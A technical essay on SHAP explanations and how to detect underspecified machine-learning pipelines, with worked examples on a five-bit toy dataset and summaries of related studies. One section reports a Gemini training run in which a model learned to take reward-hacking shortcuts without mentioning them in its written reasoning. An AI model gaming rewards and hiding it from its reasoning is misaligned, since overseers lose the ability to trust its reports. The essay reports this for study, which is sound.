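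Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, SHAP is the only way to write a prediction as the average prediction plus feature contributions that has three properties. The total must equal the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the predictor changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. The theorem doesn't specify how to choose v, and SHAP has two versions that differ in this choice.

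Most predictors need a value for every feature, so someone has to fill in the unknown ones. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features, so the missing values come from cases that match the known ones. This is *conditional SHAP*. To make the calculation easier, they then assume that the features are independent and draw the missing values without regard to the known ones. That approximation is now a separate method called *interventional SHAP*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent. D1 does not meet this condition, because bits 2, 3 and 5 are as strongly dependent as possible.

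### One string explained under four rules

Rule 2, Rule 3, Rule 5 and the Majority Rule all label the string 01101 POS. We count POS as 1 and NEG as 0, and use the eight strings of D1 as background. Each rule has an average output of 1/2 on D1 and an output of 1 on this string, so its five attributions must add up to the difference, 1/2.

Interventional SHAP gives Rule 2 the attributions (0, 1/2, 0, 0, 0). While bit 2 is unknown, half of the filled-in strings have a 1 there, so the average output is 1/2. Once bit 2 is known, the output is always 1. Bit 2 therefore adds 1/2 regardless of the order in which the bits are revealed, and the other bits add nothing. For Rules 3 and 5, the whole 1/2 likewise goes to the rule's own bit.

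For the Majority Rule, if only one of the three bits is known, the other two come from the same D1 string, so they are both 1 or both 0, and the majority follows them. The average output is still 1/2. If two of the bits are known to be 1, the output is 1. The second bit to become known therefore accounts for the whole increase of 1/2. Each bit is second in a third of all orders, so each gets a third of 1/2, or 1/6.

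Conditional SHAP, by contrast, gives the same result for all four rules. Once any one of bits 2, 3 and 5 is known to be 1, the only matching strings in D1 are the four POS strings, and every rule outputs 1 on those. The increase comes from whichever of the three bits becomes known first, so each bit again gets 1/6.

| Predictor | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | (0, 1/2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6) |
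| Rule 3 | (0, 0, 1/2, 0, 0) | (0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6) |
| Rule 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1/2) | (0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6) |
| Majority Rule | (0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6) | (0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6) |

Interventional SHAP separates Rule 2 from the Majority Rule, although the two had identical scores on the stratified, shifted and contrastive tests in the earlier table. This supports Hinns and colleagues' claim. Conditional SHAP separates none of the four rules, so the explanations would agree perfectly and the method would pass a pipeline that can return any of the four. Whether the method works on Hinns and colleagues' own example therefore depends on the version of SHAP, and their paper does not state which one they used.

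### Which inputs each version uses

Conditional SHAP fails here because it uses only the rules' outputs on D1, where the rules agree. On real data, equally accurate predictors usually give somewhat different scores, so their conditional explanations can differ too. But those differences can come only from outputs on inputs that resemble the data, and an ordinary test set already samples such inputs.

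Interventional SHAP runs the predictor on strings outside the data. For example, with bit 2 known and the rest taken from 00000, it runs the predictor on 01000, which is not in D1. Rule 2 labels this string POS and the Majority Rule labels it NEG. Going through every group of known bits and every background string produces all 32 possible strings, including the 24 on which the rules could differ.

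*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the same sensitivity in an experiment. The experiment starts with a model for which interventional SHAP rates one feature as the more important for every data point, then changes the model's behaviour only where data are scarce. The interventional values change drastically. The paper treats this sensitivity as a defect, but it is mostly an advantage when looking for underspecification, because held-out accuracy barely constrains behaviour in those regions. The drawback is that two predictors may get different explanations because of inputs that neither will ever receive.

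Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as recommending the interventional version for almost every use, and Aas, Jullum and Løland as preferring the conditional one for risk management, where strongly correlated features can otherwise receive implausibly large attributions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. Conditional values reflect correlations in the data, and can credit a feature that the predictor never uses. In the table, for instance, Rule 2 gets 1/6 each for bits 3 and 5. Interventional values reflect how the particular model behaves, but computing them involves testing it on impossible inputs. The interventional version is better suited to a developer comparing equivalent predictors, who wants to know how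 the models differ.

Another approach is to train a model so that a missing feature is a normal input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct text with random words removed. Removing a word to measure its effect then produces the kind of input the model was trained on. This solves the problem of strange inputs for models trained that way, but it cannot explain an existing predictor. On D1, such training would reward a predictor for using whichever of the three bits were present, so the training would no longer favour a rule that uses only bit 2.

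### The objection from edited inputs

Interventional SHAP is itself calculated from outputs. It replaces some of an input's features with values from another case, runs the predictor and records how the output changes. This amounts to a contrastive evaluation with a very large number of edits. A tester who ran all the same edits could calculate the SHAP values from the results. Two predictors with the same output on every possible input must therefore have the same SHAP values. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, ensured that their estimates had this property by using the same random samples for every model.

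A complete enough test of outputs would capture all the information in SHAP values, so the claim that such tests do not measure explanations is false in its strongest form. Hinns's thesis comes close to acknowledging this when it describes contrastive evaluations as a way to analyse the assumptions behind a single prediction.

The outputs can even contain information that the explanation lacks. An *All-Three Rule*, which labels a string POS only if bits 2, 3 and 5 are all 1, also fits D1 perfectly. Like the Majority Rule, it treats its three bits alike, so SHAP has to divide the 1/2 equally among them, and 01101 again gets (0, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6). The two rules have the same SHAP values on every string in D1 but label 12 of the 32 possible strings differently. An ordinary contrastive test can distinguish them, because changing bit 5 in the eight D1 strings changes four of the All-Three Rule's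 labels and none of the Majority Rule's.

This is a counterexample to what Hinns and colleagues call their core assumption, that two predictors which give the same explanation for a prediction encode the same inductive bias and should count as the same. (An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one way of generalising over another.) If two predictors have different SHAP values, calculated exactly by the interventional method, then they differ somewhere, but predictors with identical values can differ too.

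Hinns and colleagues list as an advantage that their approach does not require altering the dataset. The objection weakens this advantage too, because SHAP itself alters the inputs without checking whether the results make sense. The comparison can be run without expert knowledge, as they say, but a developer who finds that half of the predictors rely on bit 2 and half on bit 5 still needs an expert to decide which bit is the right one.

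The scores that testers usually report do not identify the features that drive a prediction. Rule 2 relies on bit 2, but a tester could not learn this from its perfect accuracy on D1, the absence of a gap between subgroups, or its flip rate of zero when the tester changes bit 3 or bit 5. A flip rate does measure reliance on the edited feature, as D'Amour and colleagues' gender deltas did for BERT, but the tester has to choose that feature in advance.

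Testing each feature separately would not be enough either, because one-bit edits to the D1 strings never change the Majority Rule's label. Interventional SHAP credits the three bits the rule uses because it also changes features in combination. A tester could do the same by hand, but each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, from 32 for five features to about a billion for thirty. SHAP has the same problem, so in practice it estimates its values from a sample of combinations. Its advantage over a hand-built contrastive test is therefore practical. It chooses the edits automatically and reduces the results to one number per feature, so a developer can notice a reliance on bit 5 without suspecting it beforehand.

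### Do disagreeing predictions signal disagreeing explanations?

Calculating explanations for many predictors takes a lot of computation. If the explanations for equally accurate predictors differed mainly in cases where the predictions also differed, a developer could find those cases by comparing predictions and skip the explanations. Brunet and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds on three public datasets about risk: missed credit-card payments, serious trouble repaying debts, and car-insurance claims.

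For each dataset they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, or 1,224 models. They formed two groups of roughly equivalent models. The first contained the best 36, which could differ in type, settings and seed. The second contained 100 models with the best configuration, trained on the same data with different seeds. The second group samples the equivalent set of one pipeline, so it measures underspecification in the sense used here.

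They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people whose records the models had not seen in training, filling in absent features independently of the present ones. For each pair of models, they checked whether the three largest attributions belonged to the same features with the same signs. They also checked for contradictions, where a feature among the top five for at least one of the models raised the person's predicted risk in one explanation and lowered it in the other. These are the average rates over all pairs and people, with a sample of 100 training cases as background:

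| Dataset | Top three differ, 100 seeds | Contradiction in top five, 100 seeds | Top three differ, best 36 models | Contradiction in top five, best 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 51.1% | 9.3% | 79.4% | 54.9% |
| Debt repayment | 35.6% | 10.4% | 59.9% | 29.0% |
| Car insurance | 43.4% | 0.6% | 76.6% | 23.6% |

Changing only the seed would give a credit-card customer a different list of three main reasons about half the time. The models agreed on decisions much more often. With a threshold that accepted half of the applicants, two equivalent models disagreed on 4.35% to 12.7% of people, depending on the dataset and the group of models.

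These figures are not directly comparable, because a decision has only two possible values, while a list of three reasons can differ in many ways. If a customer's third and fourth most important features are almost tied, a tiny change in the model can swap them, which counts as a disagreement. Contradictions, where one copy treats a feature as helping the applicant and another treats it as hurting, are more serious but were much rarer among the 100 copies. They occurred in between 0.2% and 2.4% of comparisons of the top three features. Much of the disagreement between seeds was therefore about which features made the list.

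The rates also depend on the explanation method. When Brunet and colleagues filled in absent features with the values of an average applicant, the share of differing lists for the 100 credit-card models rose from 51.1% to 72.1%, even though the models and the people were the same. A statement that two predictors "explain a decision differently" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background values used in the explanations.

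To measure disagreement between predictions, they used *epistemic uncertainty*. If pⱼ is the probability that model j assigns to the bad outcome, and H is the entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is, then

uncertainty = H(average of the pⱼ) − average of the H(pⱼ).

If two models both predict 50%, the uncertainty is zero because their predictions are the same. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is again 50%, but the uncertainty is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

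Brunet and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the share of top-five features on which two explanations agreed. The correlation would be strongly negative if disagreement between predictions were a good warning sign of disagreement between explanations. It was close to zero on the credit-card and insurance data (−0.17 to 0.23) and more negative on the debt-repayment data (−0.34 to −0.58), where the uncertainty would have given some warning. A developer has no obvious way to know in advance which kind of dataset they have. Brunet and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a prediction is not a reliable guide to uncertainty about its explanation.

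They explain the result by noting that a prediction depends on a model's value at one point, while an explanation depends on how the model behaves around that point. Their analysis of linear models shows that contradictions become more likely when features are correlated, because a model can then shift weight between them with little effect on its fit.

D1 allows an extreme version of this. Suppose one predictor scores a string as 2x₂ − x₃ and another as 2x₃ − x₂, where x₂ and x₃ are bits 2 and 3. Both give 1 to every POS string in D1 and 0 to every NEG string, so their predictions on D1 are identical. For a linear score, interventional SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between its value and its average. On 01101 the first predictor gets (0, 1, −1/2, 0, 0) and the second gets (0, −1/2, 1, 0, 0), so bit 2 counts in favour of POS in the first explanation and against it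 in the second.

Brunet and colleagues compared predictions on ordinary cases, so their results apply more to the ordinary held-out test than to stress tests. A contrastive test that changed only bit 2 would expose the difference between those two linear scores. These experiments do not show whether stress-test scores would have identified the customers with unstable explanations.

### Written reasoning is a different kind of explanation

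Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as an account of why the model gave that answer. Unlike SHAP values, which an outside procedure calculates from the model's outputs, the written reasoning is itself an output, so training can change it like any other. Madsen and colleagues warn that such text can sound convincing even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

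Reinforcement learning can teach a model to take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Gemini training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

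Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained vocabulary related to hacking, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of training as at the start, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its behavior was getting worse.

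In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model and one comparison run, so it does not show how much the effect would vary with the random seed. Still, the model's stated reasons and its behaviour clearly moved in opposite directions, and Google uses this result to explain why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

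Each kind of explanation therefore needs to be measured separately. Two copies of a language model could write similar reasoning but rely on different features of the prompt, or rely on the same features but describe them differently. In Google's run, an unmentioned shortcut could not be detected from the reasoning alone, so the evidence had to come from the solutions. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can also run a contrastive evaluation that removes it from the task. If the solution changes, the model was probably using the shortcut, whether or not its reasoning mentioned it.

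## Measuring agreement between explanations, and how far to trust it

To compare the explanations of many predictors, a developer needs a way to turn them into a single number. Hinns and colleagues do this with rankings. They train K predictors from one pipeline, keeping only those whose performance exceeds a threshold. For each predictor, they add up every feature's SHAP values over the whole dataset and rank the features by their totals. The score T is the average agreement between these rankings over all pairs of predictors:

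T = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ τᵢⱼ.

Here τᵢⱼ is the Kendall correlation (Kendall's τ) between the rankings from predictors i and j, and the sum counts each pair once.

Suppose three predictors rank four features as 1234, 1243 and 4321. Four features form six pairs. The rankings 1234 and 1243 order five pairs the same way and one differently, so their correlation is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. The rankings 1234 and 4321 order every pair differently, which gives −1, and 1243 and 4321 order only one pair the same way, which gives −0.67. The average of the three correlations is T = −0.33.

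Hinns and colleagues take a larger T to mean less underspecification, and give its range as −1 to 1. With more than two predictors, however, T cannot reach −1, because two rankings that are both the reverse of a third must be identical. The lowest value for three predictors is −1/3, so the three in the example disagree as much as possible. For 100 predictors it is −1/99, or about −0.01. In practice, the scale therefore runs from about 0 to 1, and a T of 0.1 is close to the worst possible result.

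### Agreement rises with more data, and so does accuracy

Hinns and colleagues tried the score on four public datasets about strings, house prices, the age of abalone and poisonous mushrooms. They drew samples of different sizes from each and trained 100 random forests on every sample. (A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees.) They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results. On all four datasets, T rose with sample size and then levelled off.

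They also built a dataset of 3,937 examples from the COVID-19 epidemic in the United Kingdom, each describing one region on one day. The forests used 25 features, including case numbers and restrictions such as school closures, to predict whether the epidemic was growing. T again rose as the sample grew from 100 to 3,500 examples.

Accuracy rose too, which makes these results hard to interpret. Underspecification concerns predictors with the same held-out accuracy, but forests trained on 100 cases are less accurate than forests trained on 3,500. The explanations of the less accurate forests may disagree only because each forest makes different errors. The level at which T stops rising is more informative, since it shows how much disagreement remains when more data of the same kind no longer reduces it.

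A direct test of T would compare pipelines with equal held-out accuracy to see whether those with a lower T have a wider spread of stress-test scores. Hinns and colleagues compared T only with sample size and accuracy, and Hinns's thesis compares its own measures with accuracy and prediction variance. Hinns calls the thesis's design a stratified evaluation, but its strata are training samples of different sizes, not subgroups of a test set. Neither work therefore shows that a low score predicts stress-test failure.

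### Signed values cancel

The published formula for T adds up signed SHAP values, so it fails on the paper's own example, D1. With D1 as background, Rule 2 gives bit 2 an attribution of +1/2 on each of the four POS strings and −1/2 on each of the four NEG strings, for a total of zero. The same happens to bit 3 under Rule 3 and bit 5 under Rule 5, so every bit has a total of zero under every one-bit rule. If the software orders tied features by position, all three rules get the same ranking and T is 1, the score of a perfectly specified pipeline.

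This problem extends beyond D1. Interventional SHAP compares the case it explains, x, with each background case z, and swapping x and z reverses the sign of every attribution. If the explained cases and the background come from the same dataset, every comparison occurs in both directions, so each feature's attributions sum to exactly zero across cases for every predictor. The totals can differ from zero with a different background or another version of SHAP, but positive and negative contributions can still cancel.

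The usual solution is to add up absolute values. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the mean absolute SHAP value as an example of a feature's overall importance, and Hinns uses absolute values in one table about the COVID-19 data. With absolute values, Rule 2 gives bit 2 a total of 4 on D1 and every other bit 0, so the three rules rank different bits first.

### Comparing explanations case by case

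The thesis avoids the cancellation by comparing explanations before it averages them. For a test case x, Hinns defines the *local underspecification index* as

Uₓ = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ λ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x)),

where φᵢ(x) is predictor i's list of SHAP values for x, λ is a measure of similarity or distance, and the sum again counts each pair of predictors once. The average of Uₓ over all test cases is the *set underspecification index*.

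In the earlier example, ten retrainings on D1 returned Rule 2 four times and Rules 3 and 5 three times each. Of the 45 pairs of predictors, 12 share a rule and have a cosine similarity of 1. The other 33 credit different bits and have a similarity of 0. The index is 12/45, or 0.27, on every string, so it detects the disagreement that the signed totals miss.

Hinns tests four choices of λ. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, so a larger value means less agreement. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the lists and ignores their overall size. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each list's average, and Kendall correlation compares only how the lists rank the features. The table shows how each measure changes when the explanation (0.40, 0.20, 0.02, 0.01) is altered in three ways.

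| Change | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every value | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap the two smallest values | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Swap the two largest values | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

T relies on Kendall correlation, which gives a swap between two negligible features the same weight as a swap between the two most important ones.

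In experiments on six classification datasets, the cosine index and accuracy both rose as the training set grew, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. But any two quantities that improve with more data would correlate like this. The mushroom data are better evidence that the index adds information beyond accuracy, because agreement kept rising after the forests had reached 100% accuracy.

The Kendall index did much worse, falling as accuracy rose on the breast-cancer and mushroom data, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.95. On the mushroom data, this is the opposite of what Hinns and colleagues found with T, which ranks totals instead of individual explanations. Hinns points out that small changes can reorder features with similar attributions, and that this problem was worse in datasets with more features.

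Ties may also have contributed, since the thesis's software puts tied features in an order. Suppose two forests each use only one of 30 features, and not the same one. If the software orders the unused features by position, the forests agree on all 378 pairs of features that neither uses, so their Kendall correlation is at least 0.74 even though they use no feature in common. As training data grows, forests use more features and this artificial agreement disappears.

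On four of the five regression datasets, the cosine index had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.99 with the variance of the predictions across training sizes. On the fifth, wine quality, there was almost no relationship, and Hinns considers variance less meaningful there. Brunet and colleagues' credit experiments suggest that such a close relationship often does not hold between equally accurate predictors, so developers may not be able to measure the variance of predictions and skip the explanations.

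The index does not need very many predictors. On the mushroom data, local cosine indices from 100 forests differed by about 0.01 on average from those based on 1,000, and indices from ten forests differed by about 0.03. But all of these predictors were random forests, which average many trees, and this probably makes their explanations more stable than those of other models.

In *A Framework for Identifying Underspecification in Image Classification Pipeline Using Post-Hoc Analyzer*, Parajuli and Racharak (2025) applied the same idea to neural networks. They compared which parts of a picture SHAP and another method, LIME, marked as important. On three image datasets, changing the network's architecture altered the explanations more than changing the optimiser or the random seed did. They ran no stress tests either, so it is unknown whether the architectures with unusual explanations would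 also fail in unusual ways.

### Equal explanations do not imply equal predictors

Both T and the index assume that predictors with the same explanations are effectively the same. The Majority Rule and the All-Three Rule are a counterexample on D1, where their SHAP values are identical. Hinns concedes that there is "no guarantee" that the assumption holds. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it also fails for much richer models.

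Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 using only their income. One applicant scores 0.7, and the average score is 0.5. SHAP must attribute the whole difference, +0.2, to income. The attribution would be the same whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score or lower it. An applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to earn more might therefore lower their score by following it.

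The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties that SHAP has. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and a feature that does not interact with others gets the same attribution as it would in a model of its own. The model class must also be flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that no decision rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling apart two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising and falling.

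Two models can also behave identically near an input but have different attributions because of background cases far from it, so a low T may reflect differences that do not matter in use.

These are worst-case results about a single explanation of a single input. In the lending example, SHAP values for applicants at many incomes would trace the whole curve, including whether it rises or falls at 0.7. Comparing explanations over a whole test set, as Hinns and colleagues do, therefore gives more information than the single explanation the theorem considers, though summing the values discards some of it.

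Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations on the premise that a good one should contain enough information to rebuild much of the model. They plot each feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values, average them into a curve, and add up the curves to form a new predictor. They then measure how well this predictor reproduces the original model's outputs on unseen data.

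We can try this on D1. Rule 2's explanations give bit 2 an effect of +1/2 when it is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. Adding the average output of 1/2 reproduces Rule 2 on all 32 strings. The All-Three Rule's explanations give each of its three bits an effect of ±1/6, so a string with two of those bits set to 1 gets a rebuilt score of 2/3, while the rule gives 0. With a threshold of 1/2, the rebuilt predictor is the Majority Rule, which differs from the All-Three Rule on 12 of the 32 strings. The two rules match perfectly on D1, so unseen strings from the same source would not reveal the error. A developer would have to run the test on shifted or edited inputs as well.

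Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets to compare SHAP with *partial dependence*, which is the model's average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every case. Partial dependence reproduced the models slightly better when features were independent, and SHAP did best on real data with dependent features. They also deliberately damaged explanations and found that some widely used quality measures gave the damaged versions better scores. For example, measures that reward simplicity can give a better score to an explanation that has lost information.

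### SHAP can disagree with itself

Two explanations can also differ because SHAP usually relies on random samples, which change from run to run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this noise by rerunning SHAP on the same trained model and input. In one example, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk, but two SHAP runs gave completely different sets of three main reasons.

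The experiment used four datasets and five types of model, with 100 background cases per run. For a neural network on two small datasets, the usual leading feature kept its place in 96–97% of runs. But on 45,000 records from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about people who struggle to repay debts, two runs gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. Changing the model's seed generally had more effect than rerunning SHAP on the small datasets, and less on the large ones. The experiment did not fully control SHAP's internal sampling, so the choice of background cases may not explain all of the noise.

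The choice of measure again affected the conclusion. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the disagreement expected from a random reference model when measured by Euclidean distance, but 10% to 65% of pairs did so on Give Me Some Credit when measured by the overlap between the top three features, depending on the model and sampling method. Near-ties between features probably explain the difference. Someone who has to give an applicant a list of reasons should care about the ranking, whereas a developer looking for a large difference between predictors may prefer a measure that accounts for the size of attributions.

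Replacing the background cases with a few representative averages made SHAP much more repeatable, but it also changed the quantity that SHAP estimates. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features in 78% to 90% of these stable explanations differed from the full-background result by more than the reference threshold. Repeatability alone therefore does not show that an explanation is accurate.

This noise could make a well-specified pipeline look underspecified. It does not explain the thesis's results, because Hinns used a version of SHAP that calculates exact values for decision trees.

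### Averaging predictors raises agreement

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tried to make explanations more consistent by combining neural networks into ensembles. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights. They measured how often two ensembles explained a person's prediction with the same five main features and the same signs.

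They also tested two ways to get more variety from a few trained networks. One adds random noise to a network's weights many times and averages the results. The other finds a path between two networks' weights along which the loss stays low, and samples more networks from it. The table shows the average agreement for SHAP explanations. Both kinds of ensemble start from four trained networks, and the last column combines noise and paths.

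| Dataset | Single networks | Ordinary ensembles | With noise and paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult Income | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Ley and colleagues checked that the SHAP values had converged, so estimation noise does not explain the disagreement between single networks. Their results help a lender who wants to give customers the same reasons after every retraining. They are less useful for diagnosing underspecification, because averaging hides the disagreement without showing which predictor was right. On D1, for example, voting among Rules 2, 3 and 5 would give perfectly consistent explanations, but of the faulty Majority Rule.

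Agreement can even rise while predictors get worse. When Ley and colleagues added more noise to the weights, explanations sometimes continued to converge as test accuracy fell. In the extreme case, predictors that give the same output for every input have SHAP values of zero for every feature, so their explanations agree completely.

Caraker and colleagues prove that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose retraining can produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally good, that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put a different feature first each time, but a ranking that is stable under retraining cannot change. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77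 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the data do not support an order.

A low T can therefore have a harmless cause. If a dataset records length in both centimetres and inches, retrained predictors may use different columns, but this doesn't matter as long as both columns are correct. Bits 2 and 5 of D1 look equally interchangeable in the training data, but the choice between them matters a great deal. T cannot distinguish the two situations because they differ in whether the correlation will hold in other data.

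### Manipulated explanations and unknown shortcuts

So far, the predictors have come from a developer who wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but an outside auditor can't assume this. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows theoretically and experimentally that widely used explanation methods are easy to manipulate, and concludes that such explanations don't prove that decisions are fair or sensible.

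*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs that often don't look like real data, so a dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. The explanation would then mostly reflect the harmless rule.

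*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proposes a defence that keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. This makes manipulation harder, but it can remove the evidence of underspecification. In D1, bits 2, 3 and 5 always change together. Each one-bit rule can be described by the direction in which its score increases, which for Rule 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Projecting this onto the directions in which D1 varies gives (0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). Rules 3 and 5 have the same projection, so the defence makes the three rules look identical, as conditional SHAP does.

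Even accurate explanations may not help people find shortcuts they do not already suspect, though finding these was one of the main reasons for using explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. The three kinds of explanation they tested, including feature attribution, were ineffective when the user did not know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a signal that the model did not use.

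*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for this purpose. It compares explanations from models that rely on a misleading signal with explanations from models that do not. This is closer to what T measures, since a difference between two models' explanations may be detectable even if neither looks odd on its own. But the comparison requires models that differ. If every predictor in the equivalent set relies on the same shortcut, as in a structural failure, their explanations can agree perfectly.

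### Using the comparison in practice

A developer should use disagreement between explanations to decide what to test next, but should first measure the noise in the explanations. To do this, the developer can explain one fixed predictor's outputs on the same cases several times, drawing new random samples each time. If the top-ranked features keep changing, the developer needs larger samples or an exact method before comparing predictors.

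The next step is to retrain the pipeline with different seeds, check that held-out accuracies are nearly equal, and explain the same cases with every predictor. If each explanation uses independent random samples, the developer can subtract the noise. Let B be the average squared Euclidean distance between the explanations of predictors a and b, and let Rₐ and R_b be the average squared distances between reruns for each predictor. Then

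corrected distance² = B − (Rₐ + R_b)/2.

For example, if B is 0.013 and both rerun values are 0.010, 0.003 remains, so about three-quarters of the apparent disagreement was noise. Rankings have no equally simple correction, but the developer can check whether the top feature changes more often between predictors than between reruns. Feature-by-feature differences are also more helpful than a single score because they show which features to investigate.

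Finally, the developer should confirm any important difference with a contrastive test on new cases. Suppose the time of day is listed as important in one predictor's explanations but not in another's. The developer changes the time of day in each record, along with any other entries that reveal it, and compares how much each predictor's score changes. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorems that once someone has defined exactly what they want to know about a model, running it repeatedly on relevant inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods.

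If both scores move equally, the explanations may have differed only because of correlated features or unrealistic inputs, and their disagreement is little reason to prefer either predictor. If one score moves much more, the developer has found a real difference in behaviour and can ask an expert which response is right. Even when the explanations agree from the start, the developer still needs the ordinary stress tests, because all the predictors may share the same fault.
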